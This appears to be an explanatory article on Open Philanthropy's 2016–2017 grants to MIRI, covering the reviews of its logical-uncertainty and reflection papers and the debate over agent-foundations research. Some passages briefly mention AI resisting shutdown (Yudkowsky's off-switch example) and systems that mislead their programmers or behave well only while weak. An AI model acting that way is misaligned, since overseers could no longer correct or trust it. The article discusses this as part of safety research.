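# Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants to MIRI and the technical reviews behind them

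## Why did Open Philanthropy fund MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2016 it received $500,000 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a funder that staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell ran together. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) lists the money as general support, which means that MIRI could spend it on any of its work. It was MIRI's largest grant up to then, as MIRI (2016) reported. With it Open Philanthropy published a long explanation that described strong reservations about MIRI's research, together with most of the expert reviews behind them. (The funder changed its name in November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.)

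### MIRI and its funder before the grant

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For several years the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). At about the same time, MIRI shifted from "movement-building" to technical research, according to its *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013). The research programme that Open Philanthropy examined in 2016 was therefore only about three years old. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in, and its budget was about $2 million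 a year by the time of the grant.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016, had advised against supporting MIRI four years earlier. He argued that MIRI's case for its work seemed wrong and that its approach might even raise the risk of an AI catastrophe (Karnofsky 2012). He later changed his mind about the risk of such a catastrophe, but was much slower to be persuaded by MIRI's research.

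### What MIRI was working on

Suppose someone builds a machine that reasons far better than people do. It will pursue whatever goals its design gives it, and the designers may have specified those goals badly. The value alignment problem is how to make such a system's goals match what people actually want.

MIRI's main response was the Agent Foundations agenda, mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein thought that the largest number of workable questions lay in designing agents that reliably pursue given objectives, even in situations their programmers never imagined (*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, 2014). MIRI called this part of the agenda highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

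MIRI modeled its approach on computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of a tree of possible moves and a procedure for searching back through it. No computer can build the full tree, but the description specifies exactly what a practical chess program approximates. Without it, a programmer would struggle to explain why a particular shortcut should work. MIRI wanted the same kind of description for general reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein granted that in many fields the application comes before the theory, but they argued that this order is too dangerous where mistakes can cost lives.

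One gap in the existing theory is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will land. A real reasoner may know every gear and still be unable to say. Similarly, the definition of pi fixes all its digits, yet someone who has not computed a distant digit can only guess it. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that, after seeing enough earlier digits, a sensible guesser should think a 3 there as likely as a 5. Probabilities that respected every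 logical connection could not express that guess, because they would have to give each possible value of the digit a probability of 0 or 1.

Reflective reasoning is a system's reasoning about computations similar or identical to its own. One of the reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrates it with software that installs a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is acceptable. If both versions check their successors by the same kind of proof, the old version has to trust reasoning like its own. It cannot justify that trust by proving its own reasoning sound, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

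Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, regarded logic as the simplest formal setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything its knowledge implies. He did not expect practical AI to run on formal proofs.

In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, had made rapid progress, and MIRI (2016) asked what would follow if similar techniques produced AI as general as human intelligence. One of the agenda's eight problems was how a classifier could detect that its training data leave a case undecided. If every training picture with a tank has a cloudy sky and every picture without one is sunny, the system should ask how to label a tank in sunshine. Another problem was how to keep a system that builds a house from tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials. MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on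 this agenda, as MIRI's *New paper* (2016) confirmed in July. Very little of that work existed when Open Philanthropy investigated, so the review dealt almost entirely with Agent Foundations.

### How the review worked

MIRI's research did not always fall within an academic field, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people clearly qualified to judge it. It decided to base its review mainly on individual papers. MIRI sent five pieces of HRAD work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with reflective reasoning inside a proof-checking program. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, a new result that MIRI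 had not yet written up.

The selection leaned towards papers by newer staff because Open Philanthropy had asked for that. It wanted to know what an additional recruit would contribute, since a larger grant would pay for recruits. It also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisors, had worked with MIRI on some of the older papers. The other advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four reviewed each paper.

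Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two reviewed each logical uncertainty paper, and one reviewed the reflection paper because few people had the background for it. These assignments add up to seven rather than eight, but both figures come from Open Philanthropy. Logical induction was not reviewed externally because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of the result and wrote reviews.

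Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, divided the questions between the external reviewers and the technical advisors in an email that Soares later published. He asked the external reviewers to judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. Their rough scale for difficulty ran from progress a graduate student could match in about a month to progress only a few people in the field could match in six months. Beckstead explicitly left AI risk out of their task. He asked the technical advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and then how much further results of that kind would help with AI risk.

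Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its bearing on safe AI, often talking with MIRI staff. Beckstead looked into MIRI's management, staffing and budget. Finally, Dewey, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

### The verdict on the research

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the Agent Foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Some of its advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued effectively.

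The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. Some thought solutions would be useful but hard to reach. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a historic scale, within the next 20 years.

On progress, both groups of reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The reflection paper was a notable exception, and readers disagreed about *Optimal Predictors*. Open Philanthropy then asked the advisors to assess the reviewed work as a whole, and summarized their view as being that the total output was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The lack of supervision mattered to the advisors because a supervised student would get substantially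 more done in the same time. This was a low assessment, given that the four papers alone have seven authors, but it applied only to the work under review, not to everything MIRI did in those 18 months.

The lukewarm reviews may be weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. MIRI had predicted them, and said that reviewers with so little time for discussion would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI staff and other safety researchers.

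The choice of papers raises a smaller doubt. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, and his list of five included a game theory paper. He gave that paper a chance of 40% or more of a "good" from an external reviewer, against 8% to 25% for the four on his list that the reviewers read. Reviewing it as the fifth item might have raised the average. But his forecasts are an uncertain guide, since he had given the reflection paper only 10% and it impressed people most.

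### Why it gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core research, and none of its reasons for the grant depended on the reviewed papers being good.

One reason Open Philanthropy funded MIRI was that it doubted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when hardly anyone else did, so few people were qualified to judge its work. Among the technical advisors, Christiano had thought about these questions longest and also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the problem better. This fits a lesson Karnofsky had drawn from his earlier scepticism, when he had taken experts' silence as a sign that they had strong counterarguments. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise. If MIRI's research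 was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, since conventional funders were unlikely to provide it.

That argument would apply to much obscure research that outsiders find hard to judge. Open Philanthropy restricted it in two ways. It already considered AI risk an outstanding cause with few people working on it full-time, and it said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

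Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more people into the field without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. MIRI's staff put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents and were pessimistic about general safety measures. Open Philanthropy thought it was healthy for some researchers to focus on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

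Open Philanthropy also thought the research might improve. Most of the researchers were fairly recent hires, and MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate MIRI's machine learning agenda above Agent Foundations, but worried that MIRI would have less of an advantage in work closer to the mainstream.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because of its past work. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention, and the advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that this early work deserved some support. MIRI had also given substantial early help to two other Open Philanthropy grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Few people could have predicted such benefits, and Open Philanthropy thought more might follow.

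Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to pay MIRI for the time its senior staff had put into the review, and it expected to ask for more of their time in future. GiveWell sometimes paid charities a "participation grant" for going through its evaluations, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort. Open Philanthropy said this reason alone would not have justified the full $500,000.

### The other reservations

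Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's conduct as well as its papers. It believed that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff that carried similar risks. These concerns were in tension with the hope that MIRI would enlarge the field. MIRI could recruit some researchers while putting off others, and Open Philanthropy did not estimate the net effect.

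MIRI also had little contact with mainstream academia and, apart from one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, very little practical experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research works best when closely connected to the most advanced machine learning, though it described this as an intuition. Much of its disagreement with MIRI came from this intuition, because the Agent Foundations agenda rested on the assumption that useful theory could be developed well before the systems it would apply to.

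### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any grant between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It would probably have committed to the top figure for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Soares had said he would stop spending additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy rejected the larger grant mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations.

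Open Philanthropy chose to give $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, partly to show others that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. The amount was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for higher-end academics in the field, though not the very best funded. Open Philanthropy did not rate MIRI's research as highly as theirs, but part of the value it saw in MIRI came from other contributions. The page for the next grant, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), adds that Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the area by 2016, so a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

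The grant covered one year, with a "strong chance" of renewal for the next. Open Philanthropy thought that most of its open questions would take more than a year to answer, and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new positive impact of another kind.

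## What did the reviewers say about MIRI's papers, and how did MIRI answer?

Open Philanthropy published nine anonymized reviews of three papers, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. External reviewers wrote five of them, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors wrote four. The advisors wrote two more reviews of these papers, which were not published because only three of the four advisors gave permission. Open Philanthropy also did not publish the reviews of Kosoy's unfinished draft or of logical induction. It described the opinions on Kosoy's draft as very mixed, so the published reviews may leave out the most disputed paper.

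MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but considered the criticisms reasonable. Soares replied to them in detail.

### A proof system that reasons about itself

HOL (higher-order logic) is a formal logic that some proof-checking programs use. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted such a program to reason about its own proofs. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove the consistency of a slightly weaker system. They therefore built a series of systems, each able to prove the consistency of the one below it.

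Each level of the tower depends on an assumption about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if n of them are enough to prove a statement inside a copy of HOL that the program is reasoning about, the statement is true outside the copy, provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes three inaccessible cardinals can therefore trust a successor that assumes two, and that successor can trust one that assumes a single cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that proves these results automatically.

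The external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, since it takes both advanced logic and software skills. Someone with that background could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, and wrote that Kumar was leading a follow-up project but that progress was slow because HOL itself needed more development.

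The two advisors whose reviews were published thought the paper was a real advance on its problem, but doubted that the problem would matter for AI safety. The first expected future AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not rely on proofs. The second thought that a system could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use, and would then probably avoid the problem. Compared with other safety research, the first rated the paper "less promising than usual" and the second rated it "fairly typical". The first also called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

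That advisor suggested easier ways around Gödel's obstacle. A designer could add enough axioms to cover any finite number of successors, or let a system improve only certain components under weak guarantees. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the component approach and found it did not help. The extra axioms would work in a narrow sense, but MIRI had no logical agents it wanted to run. It was studying the failure as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning. He also doubted that heuristic systems would avoid the problem, because a heuristic approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too.

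Soares nevertheless agreed that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He traced most of his disagreement with the advisors to two other questions, which reviews of individual papers could hardly settle. He thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be much harder than they expected. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of powerful AI came first.

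### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, is about logical uncertainty. Ideally, a program would give every statement of arithmetic a probability, and these probabilities would be consistent with one another. For example, a contradiction would get probability 0, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true would be the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute such an assignment.

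The paper therefore describes a program that keeps improving its estimates. Given a statement f and a number n that sets how much work to do, it returns an estimate M(n, f). As n grows, the estimates approach probabilities that are consistent with each other. Inductive coherence is an additional requirement for chains of statements in which each implies the next. If the program estimates the first statement at n = 1, the second at n = 2 and so on, those estimates must also converge to a fixed value. The main result is that a program can meet this requirement.

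Neither external reviewer was impressed. One of them, who was researching decisions under limited computation, saw no reason to single out this requirement. The reviewer also pointed out that the program's running time is double-exponential. If it takes 2^(2^n) steps, it needs about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. In practice, someone has to stop the program early and use its current estimate. The reviewer strongly suspected that no general procedure could determine how far that estimate was from its final value. It was also unclear what the final value would mean for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The other external reviewer wanted natural examples in which this program gave sensible probabilities and earlier programs did not.

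An advisor in Open Philanthropy's collection argued that a stronger reasoner need not be a safer one. A system that misses some patterns can still be safe if it is suitably unsure about what it cannot prove. An inductively coherent system, however, could assign certainty to an unproved claim, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. That guarantee of eventual correction would not protect people who acted on the answer before then.

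The advisor preferred to study how real systems fail. For example, Q-learning, a popular method for training AI systems by reward, systematically overestimates future reward. Researchers had recently corrected this with a variant called double Q-learning, and the advisor expected good safety research to resemble that work.

Soares accepted that the lack of natural examples was a weakness. He was less concerned about speed, because MIRI was looking for an ideal method rather than a practical one. The existing ideal methods of prediction are uncomputable, meaning no program can carry them out however long it runs, so even a double-exponential program was progress by that standard. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He answered the safety objection only by saying that MIRI was using simple models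 to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, which leaves the advisor's example of a falsely certain system unanswered.

### Predictions whose results arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, treats logical uncertainty as a forecasting problem. In online learning, a forecaster makes one prediction after another and learns from the results. It can consult other prediction rules, called "experts", and the goal is to predict almost as well as the best of them. In this paper each result is the output of a computation, so it arrives only when the computation finishes, and the delays can grow without limit.

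An external reviewer illustrated the difficulty with an example in which the result of prediction n arrives exp(n) steps later, where exp(n) is about 2.718 multiplied by itself n times. The 10th result takes about 22,000 steps and the 14th about 1.2 million. The forecaster has received 13 results after a million predictions and 20 after a billion. In general, it receives only about log T results in T predictions, which the reviewer considered too few to identify the best expert.

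The paper therefore proves a weaker result. It assumes that the panel includes an expert that always makes the best prediction possible from the results so far, and that the penalty for errors has a convenient mathematical shape called strong convexity. Under these assumptions, the algorithm's penalty on each prediction eventually gets arbitrarily close to that expert's.

The objection in the published advisor review was that the result depends mostly on the first assumption, which amounts to assuming that a rule that predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well. The external reviewer who gave the delay example also thought it almost self-defeating to allow unlimited computing power, since the original question arises from a lack of it. This reviewer asked why the paper had not simply used a standard method that averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to experts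 with better records.

Soares answered that the paper includes an example designed to defeat this method. In the example, each flip of a fair coin determines a long run of identical results. After a long run of heads, the expert that always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the weighted average becomes almost certain of heads, even though the next coin is just as likely to land tails. He thought the result was less trivial than the reviewer had recognized, though still not very large.

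The same reviewer found several problems in the proof and concluded that its validity "cannot be established", but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. Certain quantities seemed to carry information about later results, which would invalidate a step that relied only on earlier results. The proof also applied a probability bound to a number that depended on chance, although the bound holds only for numbers fixed in advance. It assumed without justification that a sequence was a Markov chain, meaning that each term depends on the past only through the term before it.

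Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published clarifications confirming that the quantities depended only on earlier results and that the sequence was a Markov chain, and MIRI added these clarifications to the paper. Soares did not mention the problem with the probability bound in his reply. The reviewer had already suggested a fix for it.

The external reviewers gave very different estimates of how hard the work was. One thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two". The reviewer who had found the proof gaps thought that an expert such as a postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The longer estimate is more credible because that reviewer had checked the proof in more detail. The same reviewer also knew of two earlier papers that covered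 unbounded delays, while the other believed nobody had studied them. But even a few weeks of expert work is not much for one of MIRI's chosen results, and Soares agreed that the algorithm was easy to find.

### Why MIRI valued easy results

Soares found neither logical uncertainty paper particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the relationship between them. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical connections, so that incompatible claims never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to respect observed patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of pi. A good reasoner needs both abilities, but the simplest methods for each turned out to conflict. MIRI's attempts to combine the methods' advantages led to logical induction.

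For this reason MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. It acknowledged that the reviewers might have missed their importance because the papers explained it badly or because it was hard to judge from the papers alone. The reviews partly support this, since the advisor who criticized *Inductive Coherence* had noticed MIRI's difficulty in reconciling two notions of good reasoning and could imagine becoming more excited about that. The external reviewers, however, had no chance to judge logical induction, which was the best evidence that the earlier papers had been productive.

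Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had a more general reason to expect MIRI's papers to look unimpressive. In an email that Soares later published, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety came mainly from clarifying concepts. His example was an AI with an off switch. People might joke that holding the switch would be dangerous, since the AI could have a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky thought real progress began when someone stated the problem precisely, by asking how to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone uses the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for doing this failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a large conceptual advance. He expected the ideas that proved useful to be simple enough that reviewers would think they could have found them themselves. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject.

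MIRI shared parts of this email with Open Philanthropy before the review, so the argument was not an excuse made up afterwards. If Yudkowsky was right, a result's difficulty is a poor guide to its value. But most simple results are not important either, so his argument does not help an outsider identify the important ones.

### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviews and warned that he had not thought very hard about them:

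| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Published external reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, both unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, both negative |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | None |

He predicted the reception of *Inductive Coherence* well, expecting most readers to find it well written and correct but to wonder how it helped with the problem. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, he correctly expected complaints that the paper ignored standard simplifications from online learning. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. Neither external reviewer called it incorrect, but both doubted that the proofs were rigorous.

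He had expected most reviewers not to understand the reflection paper, but the one reviewer who read it called it exceptionally well written. One favourable review is not strong evidence against a 10% forecast, but it shows that an outside expert could appreciate MIRI's work without long conversations with its staff.

### Was the review a fair test?

The choice of papers probably made MIRI's output look somewhat weaker. Open Philanthropy did not review *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the game theory paper on Soares's list. The paper is about players who learn to predict one another, and the problem is to find a large set of strategies for which each player's initial beliefs allow for what the others will actually do. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had published it at an established AI conference, and Soares had thought it the most likely to get a good review. Open Philanthropy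 did not explain the omission on its grant page. It may have left the paper out because the work drew on an earlier paper that Christiano had co-written, and it wanted to avoid his collaborations with MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's preference for newer staff would also make the review less informative about MIRI's best work, but it is a weaker excuse for the poor reviews, because the two poorly received papers were not written only by newer staff. Soares, the executive director, co-wrote both, and Fallenstein, who had helped him write the Agent Foundations agenda, co-wrote one.

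The two external reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* in Open Philanthropy's collection based their verdicts on whether the definition helped with reasoning under limited computation. One left the question about difficulty blank, and the other could not judge it. Their reviews therefore don't support the worry that reviewers measured the difficulty of MIRI's theorems and overlooked the value of its theory. But both reviewers expected a theory to say something about practical reasoning, while MIRI wanted to work out the ideal case first.

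One of these reviewers had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer liked the general area but not the problems MIRI had chosen. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit established methods, because it hoped some deep problems were more neglected than hard. That is a reasonable strategy for a small nonprofit, but it means few established researchers will be comfortable judging the results.

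The advisors' research may have affected their view of what was relevant. As MIRI noted, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning systems. People who had chosen that approach might be too quick to dismiss an alternative, and the advisor who cited double Q-learning as a model was judging MIRI partly by the standards of machine learning. But Christiano knew MIRI's work from the inside, and the advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* thought the general approach was worth exploring, even though the paper contributed little. Any such bias would mainly affect the judgement that Agent Foundations had little relevance to AI risk. It would not explain the low opinion of the two logical uncertainty papers, because the external reviewers shared it and Beckstead had told them to leave AI risk aside.

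## Why did Open Philanthropy increase its support in 2017 while still sceptical?

Reviewers in 2016 judged MIRI's papers one at a time, which could not settle whether the research, if completed, would make advanced AI safer. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy took up that question in mid-2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He presented the essay as a snapshot of his own beliefs. Colleagues, technical advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and he thought some of the essay was very likely mistaken, though he did not know which parts.

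### The argument for HRAD

Dewey had tried to write a detailed case for HRAD, but his versions neither persuaded him nor seemed to capture MIRI's views. He used a simpler argument instead, which he and Karnofsky put in their own words. According to this argument, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they need that account first. On this view, HRAD is basic science, like Turing's work on computation, and its main value is that it protects against unforeseen problems.

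In his reply to the essay, Soares accepted this as a decent summary but changed two parts of it. He did not think every minor flaw would be dangerous. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work, or one that was misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He worried about design choices that look small early on and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that relies on the marker can run past the memory reserved for the text, and this still causes security holes decades later.

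Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems. MIRI already had several kinds of failure in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers, or one that pursues the intended goal only while it is weak. But it did not match each research problem to one failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and expected that a general understanding of such reasoning would make many failures easier to address. Soares's version is more plausible than the one Dewey described, since it does not depend on small errors being fatal. It is also harder to test, because no particular failure would show whether the research had helped.

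*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments that people often conflate. "Incidental utility" is the modest claim that HRAD teaches something useful for safety. "Deconfusion" is the claim that people must understand agency much better before they can align powerful AI, even if no exact theory results. "Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from scratch, and "prediction" requires a theory that can forecast the behaviour of any system, however it was built. Rice and Manheim count Soares among the supporters of deconfusion and read Dewey as criticizing the hope for an exact theory, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. The safety researcher Rohin Shah criticized deconfusion itself, arguing that an inexact theory is too many steps away from real systems to help with them.

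### Why Dewey doubted it

Dewey agreed with much of the argument. He found the existing ideal models unsatisfying, including AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of it that made them confident it was aligned. He doubted whether HRAD would supply that description.

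Dewey knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete formal description to design an AI system or to explain and fix its faults. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but that is a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. A neural network that learns to predict its next input might in theory approximate some ideal predictor, but an engineer might learn nothing from that description about how the network could fail. Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%, and much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

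Soares answered that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and noted that machine learning researchers still find Bayesian justifications useful. These examples show that basic theory can help AI, but not that HRAD is such theory. In the discussion below his essay, Dewey suggested a more direct test: whether HRAD could help explain how a system like the Go-playing program AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo in effect estimates the outcome of a search through possible games that would take too much computation to complete, which is a form of logical uncertainty. Dewey thought that attempts to apply formal descriptions to existing systems were most likely to make him more optimistic.

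Dewey's next objection was that few AI researchers advocated HRAD. On this point he gave the most weight to the opinions of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia might have put people off. But Dewey thought the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some of them had found the work novel and impressive in several cases. Researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI promoted. For instance, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

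Dewey knew of one case in which good work by MIRI seemed to have gone unrecognized. He was fairly sure that its decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously. Few other philosophers championed it. AI researchers could have overlooked the value of HRAD in the same way, but he had no comparable group of experts who had examined it and vouched for it.

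### The rival approach

Dewey also thought "learning to reason from humans" was a better option. This means training a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could also check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or their approval was uncertain. It would not need to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted Paul Christiano's image of the right behaviour as a point inside a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours. Even a system that had learned only roughly what people want would ask them and avoid manipulating them, and it could improve from there.

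MIRI was less hopeful about such methods. Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new approaches that had a firmer theoretical basis than existing machine learning. Dewey responded to the general worry by arguing that if a lack of theory did cause serious problems, some would probably appear in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could notice them. He granted that other failures would appear only in very capable systems.

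A commenter on Dewey's essay objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. It had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it. Christiano accepted the basic point, but answered that his ideas were much easier to criticize because he was already writing them as code, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems. Logical induction, for example, has reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. The commenter still worried that if human overseers forbid a dangerous technique, their system may fall behind a rival's that uses it.

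Christiano's answer is a good reason not to assume that his approach had more hidden flaws than MIRI's, but it does not show that his approach would work. Dewey called his own arguments on this point "pretty loose". They were also not fully independent of his other objections, because he based them heavily on the writing of Christiano, one of the technical advisors whose opinions he had already counted against HRAD.

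### From 20% to 10%

Dewey first assumed that HRAD was highly mature and that people had done relatively little other alignment research. Under these assumptions, he saw about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. When he allowed for other research, the figure fell to about 10%, which he considered the relevant number for funding decisions.

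Halving the 20% to 10% assumes that other research would make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped. Dewey didn't show a calculation. He gave a tentative 75% to the claim that other research looked more promising, but if that research had a 75% chance of making HRAD redundant in every case, his 20% would have fallen to 5%. The 10% makes sense if HRAD is most useful where learning from humans fails, and Dewey said that problems with that approach would make him more optimistic about HRAD. He also assumed that people would do a reasonable amount of the other research. Both numbers are conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so the chance that MIRI would get there and that the result would help was lower still.

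A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is still valuable. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference, and MIRI could expand the work with more funds. However, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD was less useful for that because it attracted few AI researchers.

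Dewey therefore wanted enough HRAD work to continue for researchers to discover it and for evidence of whether it was useful to accumulate. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for this, and he was "ambivalent" about paying for more. One commenter replied that a topic with a 10% chance of being decisive deserved as many people as were available. That follows only if those people have nothing more useful to work on, and Dewey thought they did. MIRI later became pessimistic about getting significant results from agent foundations in time and moved away from the area, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024).

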